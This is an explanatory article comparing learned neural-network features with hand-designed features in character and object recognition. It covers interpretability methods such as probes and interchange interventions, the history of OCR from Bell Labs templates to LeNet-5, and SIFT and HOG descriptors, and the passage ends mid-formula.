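# Do Neural Networks Learn the Features Engineers Once Designed by Hand?

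## What it means for a learned feature to match a hand-designed one

In pattern recognition, a feature is a property of an input that a program measures to identify the input. A program that reads handwritten digits might look for a loop at the top of an image and a vertical stroke at the lower right, and output "9" when it finds both. For decades, engineers chose these properties and wrote the code to measure each one. With a neural network, they instead supply thousands of images with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until most of its answers are right. The network may read 9s very well even though nobody specified a loop, which raises the question of whether it must contain a loop detector.

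The loop-and-stroke description comes from *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, which uses it as an example of a rule that is easy to state but hard to program. Some people leave the loop open and others slant or curl the stroke, so the rule needs an exception for each habit. The chapter's 74-line program trains a small network that classifies more than 96 percent of digits correctly without any such rules.

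### From pixels to units

3Blue1Brown's introductory lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* describes a network of about this size. The input is a 28 by 28 pixel image, with each pixel represented by a number between 0.0 (black) and 1.0 (white). These 784 numbers form the first layer. The network then has two middle layers of 16 units each and an output layer of ten units, one for each digit. Each unit, or neuron, holds a single number called its activation, and the output unit with the highest activation gives the network's answer.

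Each unit after the first layer computes its activation from the layer before it:

a = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations of the previous layer, and the weights w₁ to wₙ set how strongly each of them counts, for or against. The bias b shifts the total. With a bias of −10, the weighted sum must exceed 10 before the unit becomes meaningfully active. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Many newer networks use a simpler function called ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. The whole network has 13,002 weights and biases, and training finds values for them.

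The weights determine what a unit responds to. Positive weights on a short horizontal strip of pixels give a high activation when the strip is bright, but a large bright blob would produce the same activation. Negative weights just above and below the strip prevent this. For example, a 3 by 3 grid of weights could have −1 in each cell of the top and bottom rows and 2 in each cell of the middle row. A bright line along the middle row, on a dark background, scores 6. A uniformly bright patch scores 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel.

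Such a grid is called a kernel, filter or template. In a convolution, the computer slides the kernel across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A 3 by 3 kernel that detects horizontal lines therefore turns a 28 by 28 image into a 26 by 26 map of where those lines are. The word "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole map of this kind, which is also called a channel. An engineer can choose the kernel's nine numbers by hand, or training can set them. The arithmetic afterwards is the same, so it makes sense to compare the two.

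Layers suggest an appealing picture, in which early units detect edges, later ones assemble edges into loops and strokes, and the last layer assembles those into digits. 3Blue1Brown presents this only as a hope, and the textbook chapter has a similar warning that nothing obliges the middle units to detect component shapes. The reason lies in what training optimises. In the chapter, the quantity to minimise is

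C = (1/2n) Σ ‖y(x) − a‖²

where n is the number of training images, y(x) is the correct answer for image x and a is the network's output. The activations of the middle layers appear nowhere in the formula. Two networks with the same outputs have the same score, whatever goes on inside them.

This also happens in practice. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that all output the same image, some trained in the ordinary way and others produced by an open-ended evolutionary process. Their internal representations differed dramatically. Drawing one image is a much narrower task than reading digits, but the result shows that we can't infer a network's parts from its behaviour alone. A network that reads 9s does not necessarily contain a loop detector, and we have to inspect it to find out whether it does.

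### Features that no single unit carries

Inspecting units one at a time can miss a feature, because a network may represent it along a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If two units have activations a₁ and a₂, then 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ is the value along one direction. The value along another is a₁ alone, so a single unit is a special case of a direction.

Some units also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these units polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether some subtle shared property explained this and concluded that none did.

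A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to compress a handful of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more than two, with some interference between them.

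Five features can be represented in two dimensions, as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, as long as features that are not neighbours are rarely present together. If one feature is present at strength 1, its two neighbours each show a false reading of 0.31 and the other two show −0.81. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes all four errors. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of 0.19 before the bias is applied, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62.

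It is less certain whether large networks use superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes it as a hypothesis for large language models, and cites work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Either way, a researcher who finds no loop unit in a digit network has not shown that the network lacks a loop feature.

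Researchers use the word "feature" in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and components of larger circuits among its meanings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that people use the word both for a part of the network and for the property of the input that the part represents. Philosophers call the part the vehicle and the property the content. In those terms, a learned feature is a content, a property of the input that a network comes to represent through training without anyone specifying it, and a unit or direction is a candidate vehicle for it. A hand-designed feature is a measurement of the input that an engineer specified in advance.

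### Four senses of "match"

A researcher who says that a trained network contains an engineer's loop detector could mean that the two have the same weights. This is easy to check in the first layer, where weights act directly on pixels and one can compare the two kernels side by side. Deeper in the network, a weight multiplies the activation of an earlier unit, so one can't interpret the weight without knowing what that unit responds to. Different weights can also do the same job, so a mismatch in weights is weak evidence that two features differ. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a layer without an activation function, such as the one that turns words into lists of numbers, one can transform all the activations and apply the inverse transformation to the weights that follow. This changes every number in the layer without changing the network's output.

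The researcher could also mean that the two detectors respond the same way to the same images. Neuroscientists have long studied cells this way, and Olah and colleagues borrowed their methods to test units that seemed to detect curves, using photographs, artificially drawn curves and rotated images. The result depends on which images the researcher tries. A detector for a ring of ink and a detector for an enclosed patch of background would agree on every 9 with a closed loop but disagree on a 9 with a gap in its loop.

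A weaker claim is that the same information can be read from the network. To test it, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations of one layer and predicts a label such as "loop" or "no loop". If the probe succeeds on new images, the layer carries information about loops. The probe has to be simple because the raw pixels carry that information too, and a powerful enough probe could work out the answer by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, observes that early researchers largely assumed that the network uses what the probe finds.

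In the strictest sense, a learned feature matches a hand-designed one if some part of the network plays the same causal role as the engineer's detector. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, replace the activations at a chosen location with those from a second input, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For digits, one could take the supposed loop detector's activations from an image of a 9 and insert them while the network processes a 1. If the network classifies a loop above a stroke as a 9, its answer should move from 1 towards 9. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes a similar requirement in its definition of a representation. The activations must carry the information, the network must use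 it, and it must be possible to insert false information so that the network treats an input as having a property it lacks.

### Readable but unused

Geiger and colleagues give a tiny network in which a probe succeeds and the causal test fails. The network adds three numbers i, j and k. It has three middle units:

- u₁ = i + j
- u₂ = i + j + k
- u₃ = k

The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is simply u₂.

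The network adds all three numbers in one step. A probe would seem to show that it adds the first two and then the third, since u₁ equals i + j and u₃ equals k for every possible input, but an interchange intervention shows that the network does not use the partial sum in u₁. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), u₁ holds 9. If the network used the partial sum, replacing the 3 in u₁ with this 9 while the network processes (1, 2, 3) would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because u₁ has an output weight of zero.

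Although this network was built to make the point, experiments suggest that training often preserves something similar to its idle unit. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models incidentally encode properties, including some that their task does not require. Probes recovered less information from smaller models, but those models were about as accurate on the main task, as one would expect if some of the information in the larger models was surplus.

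*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The paper identifies which items a probe relies on and which affect the model's output. Removing items that the probe and the model shared flipped the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. A successful probe can therefore sometimes point to what causes the output, but its accuracy alone is not enough to tell when it does.

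### Rediscovered, unanticipated, or without a short description

A learned feature can relate to the engineers' list in three ways. It may be a feature that engineers had already designed by hand and the network has rediscovered, such as an edge detector, the standard example. It may be unanticipated, meaning that no engineer had listed it but people can describe it once they have found it. Or it may have no short description that predicts when it is active. A feature on the engineers' list, such as the loop from the opening example, may also have no counterpart in the network, just as i + j has no role in the computation above.

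The last two outcomes are distinct, because people can understand a feature that is missing from the engineers' list. For example, Olah and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. These units respond to coarse patterns on one side and fine patterns on the other, which seems to help in finding the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected them and were confused by them at first, but one sentence is enough to describe them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite a case from arithmetic in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A small network learned modular addition (the kind used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2) by a method built on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as waves. People came to understand this method only in retrospect.

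A feature is nameable if a short human description predicts its behaviour well. A researcher can show this by writing the description and testing it on new inputs. It is harder to show that a feature has no such description, because a failed search may only mean that the search was too short, or that it examined single units when the feature lay along a direction in activation space. High-low frequency detectors, for example, would have seemed to have no short description until somebody worked out what they were.

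### What interpretability has riding on this

Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers split a network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start with a list of concepts and look for parts that correspond to them. This list resembles the one engineers used to write, and the search can find only what is on it. Both approaches depend on networks having parts that people can describe.

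The best-known version of that assumption comes from Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, who proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. They called the claim speculative and deliberately stated it strongly, following the example of the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, one of which proved badly wrong. They had spent thousands of hours examining individual neurons, which persuaded them that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable, if not always easily.

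Olah and colleagues also reported that many researchers considered the existence of meaningful neurons almost trivial, while many others deeply doubted it. Some sceptics held that networks rely mainly or only on texture, local structure or patterns that people cannot perceive. Others accepted that meaningful features exist but thought them less important than uninterpretable ones, or suspected that researchers had misread the neurons that looked interpretable. Olah's team thought part of the problem was that people lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates closely with an object. The two would respond alike to ordinary photographs, so telling them apart requires unusual images or an intervention. The team also considered polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, a major obstacle to their own programme, because when a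 neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are in effect 25 connections to untangle.

The definition of "feature" can bias the answer. In their glossary, Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any single number computed from it, which allows for features that nobody can describe. Barez and colleagues use the word for representations of human-interpretable concepts. This makes every feature understandable by definition, but leaves open how much of a network's computation such features cover. They allow that a network may also have concepts with no natural human description, and they note that most research has concentrated on the ones people readily understand. Some of the field's successes may therefore reflect which concepts researchers chose to study.

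Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one correct set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. Similarly, they would judge a division of a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, so two researchers could divide the same network into different features and both be right. If Williams and colleagues are right, there is no single fixed list of learned features to compare with the engineers' list.

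## Hand-designed features in character recognition and what replaced them

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into characters that a computer can store and search. Engineers have worked on OCR since the mid-1950s. In *Feature Extraction Methods for Character Recognition*, Trier, Jain and Taxt (1996) surveyed the features that engineers had designed for it and judged that the choice of features was probably the most important factor in a system's accuracy.

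A useful feature varies little between two people's 5s and a lot between a 5 and a 6. It also helps to have few features, because each one increases the number of training examples needed. Trier and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a statistical classifier needs five to ten examples of each character per feature. By that rule, using all 256 pixels of a 16 by 16 image as features would take at least 1,280 examples of each digit. The main families of hand-designed features reduce the image to something more compact or more stable, except template matching, which uses the image as it is.

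| Family | What the program measures |
|---|---|
| Template matching | How much the whole image differs, pixel by pixel, from a stored example |
| Zoning | The average darkness in each cell of a grid laid over the character |
| Projection histograms | The amount of ink in each row and column |
| Moments | How the ink spreads around its centre of gravity |
| Transforms | The strength of each of a set of standard patterns, such as waves, that add up to the image |
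| Contour features | The shape of the character's outline |
| Skeleton features | Loops, junctions and stroke ends, after thinning the strokes to lines |

### Templates, grids and moments

In template matching, the program compares the image Z with a stored template T for each character by computing

D = Σ (Z(x, y) − T(x, y))²

over all pixels, and picks the template with the smallest D. The weakness of this method is easy to see with a "1" drawn as a vertical line 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, where ink counts as 1 and background as 0. If the writer places the line one pixel to the right of the template's, 20 template pixels have no ink and 20 ink pixels have no template, so D is 40. A blank image would have a D of only 20 and would count as the better match.

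Zoning tolerates such shifts better, because a stroke can move within a grid cell without changing the cell's average. A 4 by 4 grid reduces the character to 16 numbers. Trier and colleagues mention a commercial system from Calera that worked this way.

Moments are sums in which each pixel's darkness counts more or less depending on its position:

m_pq = Σ Z(x, y) xᵖ y^q

If the program measures x and y from the character's centre of gravity, the moments don't depend on where the character sits in the image. The moment with p = 2 and q = 0 then measures how widely the ink spreads horizontally, and the one with p = 0 and q = 2 measures the vertical spread. After a correction for size, their sum stays the same when the character rotates. The sum therefore helps to identify a part lying at any angle on a conveyor belt, but it can't be used to distinguish a 6 from a 9, because a 6 turned upside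 down is a 9. An engineer has to decide for each task which differences a feature should ignore.

Some of these features are hard to picture. One list contained 52 moment invariants, of order (p + q) up to 9. An engineer can write down the formula for each, but few people could look at a handwritten 5 and predict the feature's value. People therefore can't always name what a hand-designed feature measures. The formulas could also be wrong. Trier and colleagues report that one set of moments was supposed to stay constant when a character was slanted or stretched but did not, and that another researcher later published corrections.

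The Karhunen-Loève transform produces features that are partly designed and partly learned. Like other transforms, it describes each image as a sum of patterns. The engineer chooses this procedure, but the patterns come from the statistics of a training set.

### Turning a digit into a graph

Skeleton features are the closest to the way people describe digits. Behnke, Pfister and Rojas built a recogniser around them in *Recognition of Handwritten Digits using Structural Information* (1997). Their program first blurs the image slightly, so that each stroke is darkest along its middle. For every ink pixel, it then counts how many of the eight neighbours are at least as dark. A pixel in the middle of a stroke usually has only two such neighbours, the ones before and after it along the line, so the program keeps only pixels with a count below three.

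The program places points along this skeleton and connects them into a line drawing, preferring connections that continue smoothly or close a shape. It then joins the lines into longer curves and builds a graph, a record of where the curves meet. It also stores measurements of each curve, including its length, centre of gravity and the total angle it turns through.

A graph consisting of a single loop is almost always a 0, and one consisting of two loops that touch at a crossing is almost always an 8. But a 6 and a 9 can have the same graph, as can a 4 and a 7, so the researchers trained a separate small classifier for each structure and used the digits' measurements to tell them apart. The training images produced about 500 different structures, of which about 300 were common enough to keep. The number needed for just ten digits gives some idea of how many exceptions the simple loop-and-stroke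 rule for a 9 would need.

The recogniser was still competitive. It correctly identified 95.3 percent of 6,313 digits from German postal codes, and the rest were split evenly between errors and images it declined to classify. Networks that took 12 by 16 pixel images directly as input scored between 95 and 96 percent.

### A zip-code reader with hand-made templates

Engineers at AT&T Bell Laboratories built a digit reader with hand-designed features and another with learned features within about a year of each other. Both read handwritten zip code digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York.

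*Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) described the first. Postal Service contractors had already found the zip codes and separated the digits, about 1,000 examples of each digit. The program scaled each digit to fit a rectangle of 20 by 32 pixels and removed its slant. It then thinned the strokes, because the width of the pen doesn't affect which digit someone wrote.

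For the thinning, the engineers designed small templates and slid them across the image. Each wanted pixel in a template adds 1 to the template's score if it contains ink, and each forbidden pixel subtracts 5 if it contains ink. The other pixels don't affect the score. If any template's score exceeds a threshold, the program deletes the pixel under that template's centre.

One template finds the top edge of a thick horizontal stroke, using three wanted and three forbidden pixels. A simple arrangement that does this job has the forbidden pixels in the row above the centre and the wanted ones in the row below. Denker and colleagues do not give the threshold, but 2.5 would work. Suppose that a long horizontal stroke is three pixels thick:

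- For a pixel in the top row, the row above is blank and the row below is full. The score is 3, and the program deletes the pixel.
- For a pixel in the middle row, both neighbouring rows are full. The score is 3 − 15 = −12, and the pixel stays.
- For a pixel in the bottom row, the row above is full and the row below is blank. The score is −15, and the pixel stays.

A second pass removes the next row in the same way. The last row has blank rows on both sides and a score of 0, so it remains as a thin line. With a penalty of 5, a single forbidden pixel outweighs all three wanted ones.

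The engineers made the template for bottom edges slightly different from a mirror image of the one for top edges. With an exact mirror image, a stroke two pixels thick would vanish, because one template would delete its top row and the other would delete its bottom row.

They then applied 49 more templates, each 7 by 7 pixels, to find features in the thinned digit. They chose lines and line ends partly because biologists had found that the visual system is sensitive to them. The template for the right-hand end of a horizontal stroke has wanted pixels at its centre and a horseshoe of forbidden pixels around them. A stroke can reach the centre without touching the horseshoe only by entering through the opening and stopping at the centre.

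The program recorded where each template matched and combined the results into 18 maps. For example, it merged two templates into a general detector for right-hand ends, and it reported an arc only when several others matched together. It then reduced each map to a grid of 3 by 5 positions. The program needs precise information about the surrounding pixels to recognise a stroke end, but only the end's rough location to tell one digit from another.

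A small network with 40 middle units learned to classify digits from these maps. It misclassified about 6 percent when it had to classify every image. A wrong answer could send a letter to the wrong city, so the engineers also let it reject doubtful images. When it rejected 14 percent, it misclassified 1 percent of the rest.

To check whether the preparation helped, the team tried the network and two older types of classifier on 256-pixel images without thinning or feature detection. All three made at least five times as many errors. The 18 feature maps had 15 positions each, which gave the classifier 270 numbers, slightly more than the 256 raw pixels, so the gain did not come from a smaller input. The features must have presented the information in a form that was easier to learn from. The test removed thinning and feature detection together, so it does not separate their contributions.

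Denker and colleagues concluded that without careful engineering, "a direct adaptive network attack would not succeed".

### The same task with learned kernels

A year later, a team with many of the same members made such an attack work. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a network directly on 16-by-16-pixel images, without thinning or hand-made templates. Back-propagation, the training method, works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

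The first layer slides four kernels of 5 by 5 weights across the image to produce four maps. The next layer averages each map over blocks of 2 by 2 units, which halves its height and width. A third layer applies 20 more kernels to these smaller maps, in combinations that produce 12 new maps, and a fourth averages again. Ten output units, one for each digit, then each compute a weighted sum of all the values in the final maps. The 24 kernels contain 600 weights in total. In the older system, engineers had to decide whether each of the 2,401 cells in their 49 feature templates was wanted, forbidden or irrelevant.

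| | Hand-designed features (Denker and colleagues) | Learned features (LeCun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Scaling, slant removal, thinning | Scaling |
| Local detectors | 49 templates of 7 by 7 | 24 kernels of 5 by 5, in two stages |
| Final grid of positions | 3 by 5 | 4 by 4 |
| Numbers passed to the classifier | 270 | 192 |
| Errors without rejection | About 6% | 3.4% overall, about 4.6% on handwriting |
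| Rejected to reach 1% error | 14% | 9% of handwritten digits |

The 3.4 percent error rate understates the learned network's error on handwriting, because the test set contained 700 printed digits as well as 2,007 handwritten ones. The network made about 92 errors on the 2,707 digits, and LeCun and colleagues state that all of them occurred on handwriting. Its error rate on handwritten digits was therefore 92 out of 2,007, or about 4.6 percent.

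Other differences make even this figure hard to compare with the earlier 6 percent. The second team had a larger collection of digits, divided it differently and added printed digits to the training set. It also used the test set to choose the rejection thresholds, which makes the 9 percent somewhat optimistic. The team attributed about half the errors on the test set to digits badly separated from their neighbours, and another quarter to wrong labels. This leaves only about 23 errors that better features could clearly have prevented.

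*Handwritten Digit Recognition*, a 1990 chapter by LeCun and colleagues, compared hand-designed and learned features more closely. They trained a system of each kind on 7,300 zip-code digits and tested it on 2,000. Both systems had to reject about 12 to 13 percent of digits to reach 1 percent error, so the learned features matched the hand-designed ones on equal data.

The learned network's lead seems to have come from later refinement. According to the 1989 paper, the network began with four times as many free parameters. The researchers then reduced it using Optimal Brain Damage, which removes the weights that matter least. They could perhaps have improved the older system too, but only template by template.

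The hand-designed system in the 1990 comparison used a special chip that could process about 100 characters per second, but the connection to the host computer limited it to about one. The learned network processed about ten per second on a standard signal processor. An engineer could reasonably have preferred the learned network if the two were equally accurate.

### What the engineers still designed

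The team that stopped designing features by hand put much of its effort into the structure of the network. Each first-layer unit receives only a 5 by 5 patch of the image, so it can detect only small patterns. All the units in a map share the same weights, so they detect the same pattern in different parts of the image. The averaging layers discard exact positions, as Denker's team had done with its 3 by 5 grid. The program also scaled every digit to a standard size before the network received it.

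These decisions reduce how much the network has to learn. It has 98,442 connections, but many share weights, so training sets only 2,578 numbers. The 1990 chapter concludes that a network does not seem able to generalise well unless engineers build in some knowledge of the task. This helps explain the success in 1989 after raw pixels failed in 1988, when the classifiers had no built-in knowledge of which pixels were neighbours. The textbook program from the previous section also lacks this knowledge and still reads digits well, but it learns from 50,000 images, and enough examples can partly make up for missing built-in knowledge.

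Features are the measurements a program makes, and an engineer who designs an architecture instead of features still decides which measurements training can choose from. A narrow enough architecture leaves training little choice. For example, a first-layer unit that receives 25 pixels cannot compute a moment of the whole digit or compare the digit with a full-size template. It can detect part of an edge, a line, a corner or a stroke end, or some less familiar pattern of the same size.

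LeCun and colleagues noted the well-known advantages of detecting local features and combining them, and wrote, "We have required our network to do this". Training set the weights, but the engineers had already decided that the features would be small, local and the same across the image. Finding small stroke detectors in such a network is therefore less surprising than finding them in a network whose units could use the whole image.

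### From LeNet-5 to current systems

By the late 1990s, some of the same researchers argued that learned features should replace designed ones in general. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) observed that a system's accuracy depended largely on how well engineers designed its features, and that this work had to be repeated for every new problem. They wrote that engineers had relied on designed features because earlier learning methods could handle only a small number of inputs. Cheaper computers, larger datasets and better learning methods had since removed that limit.

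LeNet-5 followed the 1989 design on a larger scale, with about 60,000 trainable parameters. In its developers' tests on a standard set of handwritten digits, networks of this type outperformed every other method they tried. A check-reading system built around LeNet-5 went into commercial use and read millions of checks.

LeNet-5 still contained a good deal of hand design. Its second set of kernels produced 16 maps, and the engineers chose which of the six earlier maps each one took as input. Six of the 16 took three earlier maps, nine took four, and one took all six. The engineers varied the inputs so that the maps would develop different features.

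The last step was more unusual. Before the output, LeNet-5 has a layer of 84 units, a number that comes from a grid of 7 by 12. For each character, the engineers drew a stylised picture on this grid, with every cell set to +1 or −1. The network's score for a character is

y = Σ (xⱼ − wⱼ)²

where the xⱼ are the activations of the 84 units and the wⱼ are the cells of the picture. The lowest score wins. This is the formula for template matching, applied to a learned layer instead of the image. The engineers thus gave a middle layer a target that they had drawn by hand. They did so because similar characters, such as a capital O and a zero, would then have similar codes, which would help a later program to correct confusions using the surrounding text. They acknowledged that this had little value for isolated digits.

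Designed features lasted much longer outside the laboratory. Hewlett-Packard began developing Tesseract, a widely used OCR engine, in the 1980s and made it open source in 2005. Tesseract approximated the outline of each character with short straight segments and matched pieces of that outline against stored prototypes. Version 4, released in 2018, added a neural network that reads a whole line of text from its pixels, but users could still choose the older method.

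Many of the OCR systems of 2025 and 2026 are vision-language models, which take an image and generate text. Examples include olmOCR, from the Allen Institute for AI, and DeepSeek-OCR, both released in 2025. Such a model can transcribe a full page, including its tables, without separate programs to isolate characters or measure their shapes. Engineers still choose the image resolution, the training documents and the size of the patches the model divides the page into. But most of these models are transformers, a type of network in which information from any patch can reach any other, so their architecture restricts the features they can learn much less than LeNet-5's did.

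### What better accuracy leaves open

Learned features replaced hand-designed ones in character recognition because they came to perform better and took less work to adapt. This is good evidence that learned features are more useful, but it does not show what they are. In the 1990 comparison, the two systems had the same error and rejection rates, which could have happened whether the learned kernels were close copies of the hand-made stroke detectors or something quite different.

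Accuracy also depends on much besides features. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2022) showed this by rebuilding an early version of the learned zip-code network, from *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). The original had made 102 errors on 2,007 test digits, or about 5 percent. The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy used digits from a newer collection, shrunk to the same size. His copy made 82 errors. He then kept the arrangement of layers but changed the training method and the function each unit applies to its weighted sum, which reduced the errors to 32. One of the most effective changes was to shift the training images at random by up to a pixel, another way for an engineer to teach a network that exact position doesn't matter. Also increasing the number of training images from 7,291 to 50,000 reduced the errors to 24.

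The error counts do not show whether Karpathy's changes altered the kernels, improved how later layers used them, or both. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between hand-designed and learned systems, since they usually differ in their classifiers and training as well as their features.

Comparing which digits each system gets wrong is more informative. Behnke and colleagues combined their graph-based recogniser with a network that worked from pixels, using the graph-based recogniser only on digits the network left unclassified. The graph-based recogniser classified about 70 percent of these digits correctly, got about 8 percent wrong and rejected the rest. Together, the two systems recognised 97.8 percent of the German postal digits, compared with about 95 or 96 percent for either alone. The researchers concluded that the two methods were largely independent.

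This suggests that the network was not making full use of the loops and junctions that the other program measured. If it had been, combining the two programs should have helped less. But two classifiers often correct some of each other's mistakes even when they use similar features, because they learned from different starting points. The paper reports no test that pairs two pixel-based networks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the difference in features.

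The Bell Labs engineers published the learned kernels in a patent, *Hierarchical constrained automatic learning neural network for character recognition* (Denker, Howard and colleagues, 1991). It shows all 24 as shaded grids, along with the maps the network produced while processing a handwritten K. The text doesn't describe what any of the kernels detects, and neither a patent nor a mail sorter required anyone to know.

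The lack of a description mattered more when the network failed. An engineer using the older system could check a misread digit against 18 maps whose meanings were known in advance and see, for instance, that the program had missed a stroke end. LeCun and colleagues wrote that their network misclassified a few images "for no discernible reason".

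## Hand-designed features in object recognition and what replaced them

The zip-code systems read digits that were already separated and scaled to a standard size, but an object in a photograph can appear at any size or angle, in any light, and partly hidden. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (Hadji and Wildes, 2018) explains that the best object recognition systems worked in two steps before deep networks replaced them. Hand-designed operations first turned the image into numbers that changed little with lighting or position, and a classifier then learned to distinguish objects using those numbers. The most successful operations measured gradients, which are the direction and strength of the change in brightness at each pixel.

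### How SIFT describes a patch

The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) finds distinctive points in an image and describes the surroundings of each with 128 numbers. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, divides the work into four stages:

1. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next. It then looks for pixels that are brighter or darker than all 26 neighbours, counting those in the versions with slightly more and slightly less blur. A blob stands out most at the amount of blur that suits its size, so the program can find it in both a close-up and a distant shot.
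2. It discards points with low contrast and points along straight edges, where a little noise could move the point a long way.
3. It sorts the gradients around each remaining point into 36 directions and takes the strongest direction as the point's orientation. It measures everything else relative to this, so rotating the photograph makes little difference.
4. It divides a 16 by 16 grid of samples around the point into 4 by 4 cells. For each cell, it adds up the strength of the gradients in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, called a descriptor.

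The sums for one cell form a gradient histogram, and a small one is easy to compute by hand. Suppose that a patch of 4 by 4 pixels shows the corner of a bright object. The four pixels at the lower right have a brightness of 10 and the other twelve have a brightness of 0. For each of the four central pixels, we subtract the left neighbour from the right one and the upper neighbour from the lower one:

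| Central pixel | Right minus left | Lower minus upper | Strength | Direction of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Upper right | 0 | 10 | 10 | Down |
| Lower left | 10 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| Lower right | 10 | 10 | √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 | Down and right |

The histogram therefore has 10 for "right", 14.1 for "down and right", 10 for "down" and 0 for the other five directions. Adding 5 to every pixel leaves the histogram unchanged, because it depends only on differences between pixels. Doubling the contrast doubles every entry, but dividing each entry by the histogram's length cancels this. The length at the original contrast is √(10² + 14.1² + 10²) = 20, which gives 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5 at either contrast.

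SIFT applies this division to all 128 numbers together. It then caps each number at 0.2 and divides again, so that a few very strong edges don't dominate the descriptor. Lowe chose the cap, the number of cells and the number of directions by experiment. A single histogram for the whole patch was very poor at telling points apart. Using more than 4 by 4 cells could make matching worse because the descriptor became more sensitive to distortion.

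As with zoning in character recognition, small shifts within a cell have little effect. Lowe took this idea from a model of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a gradient in one direction but tolerate small shifts in its position. In earlier experiments with computer models of objects, allowing such shifts had raised recognition accuracy from 35 to 94 percent when the objects were rotated by 20 degrees.

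### Histograms of oriented gradients

Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) in 2005 to find pedestrians. HOG uses similar histograms but computes them across a whole window of 64 by 128 pixels instead of looking for distinctive points. It divides the window into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and computes a histogram of nine directions for each cell. It treats opposite directions as the same, since a person in a dark coat against a pale wall has the same outline as one in a pale coat against a dark wall.

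The program then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 and normalises each block separately, which compensates for shadows that cover only part of the window. The window has 7 × 15 blocks, each with 4 cells of 9 numbers, for a total of 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier learns one weight for each number and uses the weighted sum to decide whether the window contains a person.

The features in SIFT and HOG are hand-designed and nameable. Each number has a short description, such as "how strongly the image brightens towards the right in this cell".

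### Combining patches into objects

SIFT describes individual patches, so recognising a cat takes a further step that combines them. *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, by Csurka, Dance and colleagues, presents one such method, the bag of visual words. It clusters descriptors from the training photographs and treats the centre of each cluster as a "word". It then assigns every descriptor in a new image to the nearest word, counts how often each word occurs, and passes the counts to a classifier. A photograph of 500 by 500 pixels typically has about 2,000 SIFT points, so a vocabulary of 1,000 words would reduce it to 1,000 counts. As Zhang and colleagues (2007) point out, these counts discard all information about where each patch was. A face with its eyes below its mouth could therefore have nearly the same counts as a normal one.

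Fisher vectors, which Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues describe in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, retain more detail about an image's descriptors than word counts do. Two images can have the same count for a word even though their descriptors lie on different sides of the cluster's centre. A Fisher vector also records how the average and spread of the image's descriptors differ from what is usual for that word. With 256 words and 128 numbers per descriptor, storing these differences takes 2 × 128 × 256 = 65,536 numbers per image.

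Deformable part models keep the layout. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) explain them in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each view of an object, such as a car from the side, the model has one coarse HOG template for the whole and around eight finer templates for parts. Its score at position s is

score(s) = R(s) + Σ maxq [Pᵢ(q) − dᵢ(q − s − vᵢ)]

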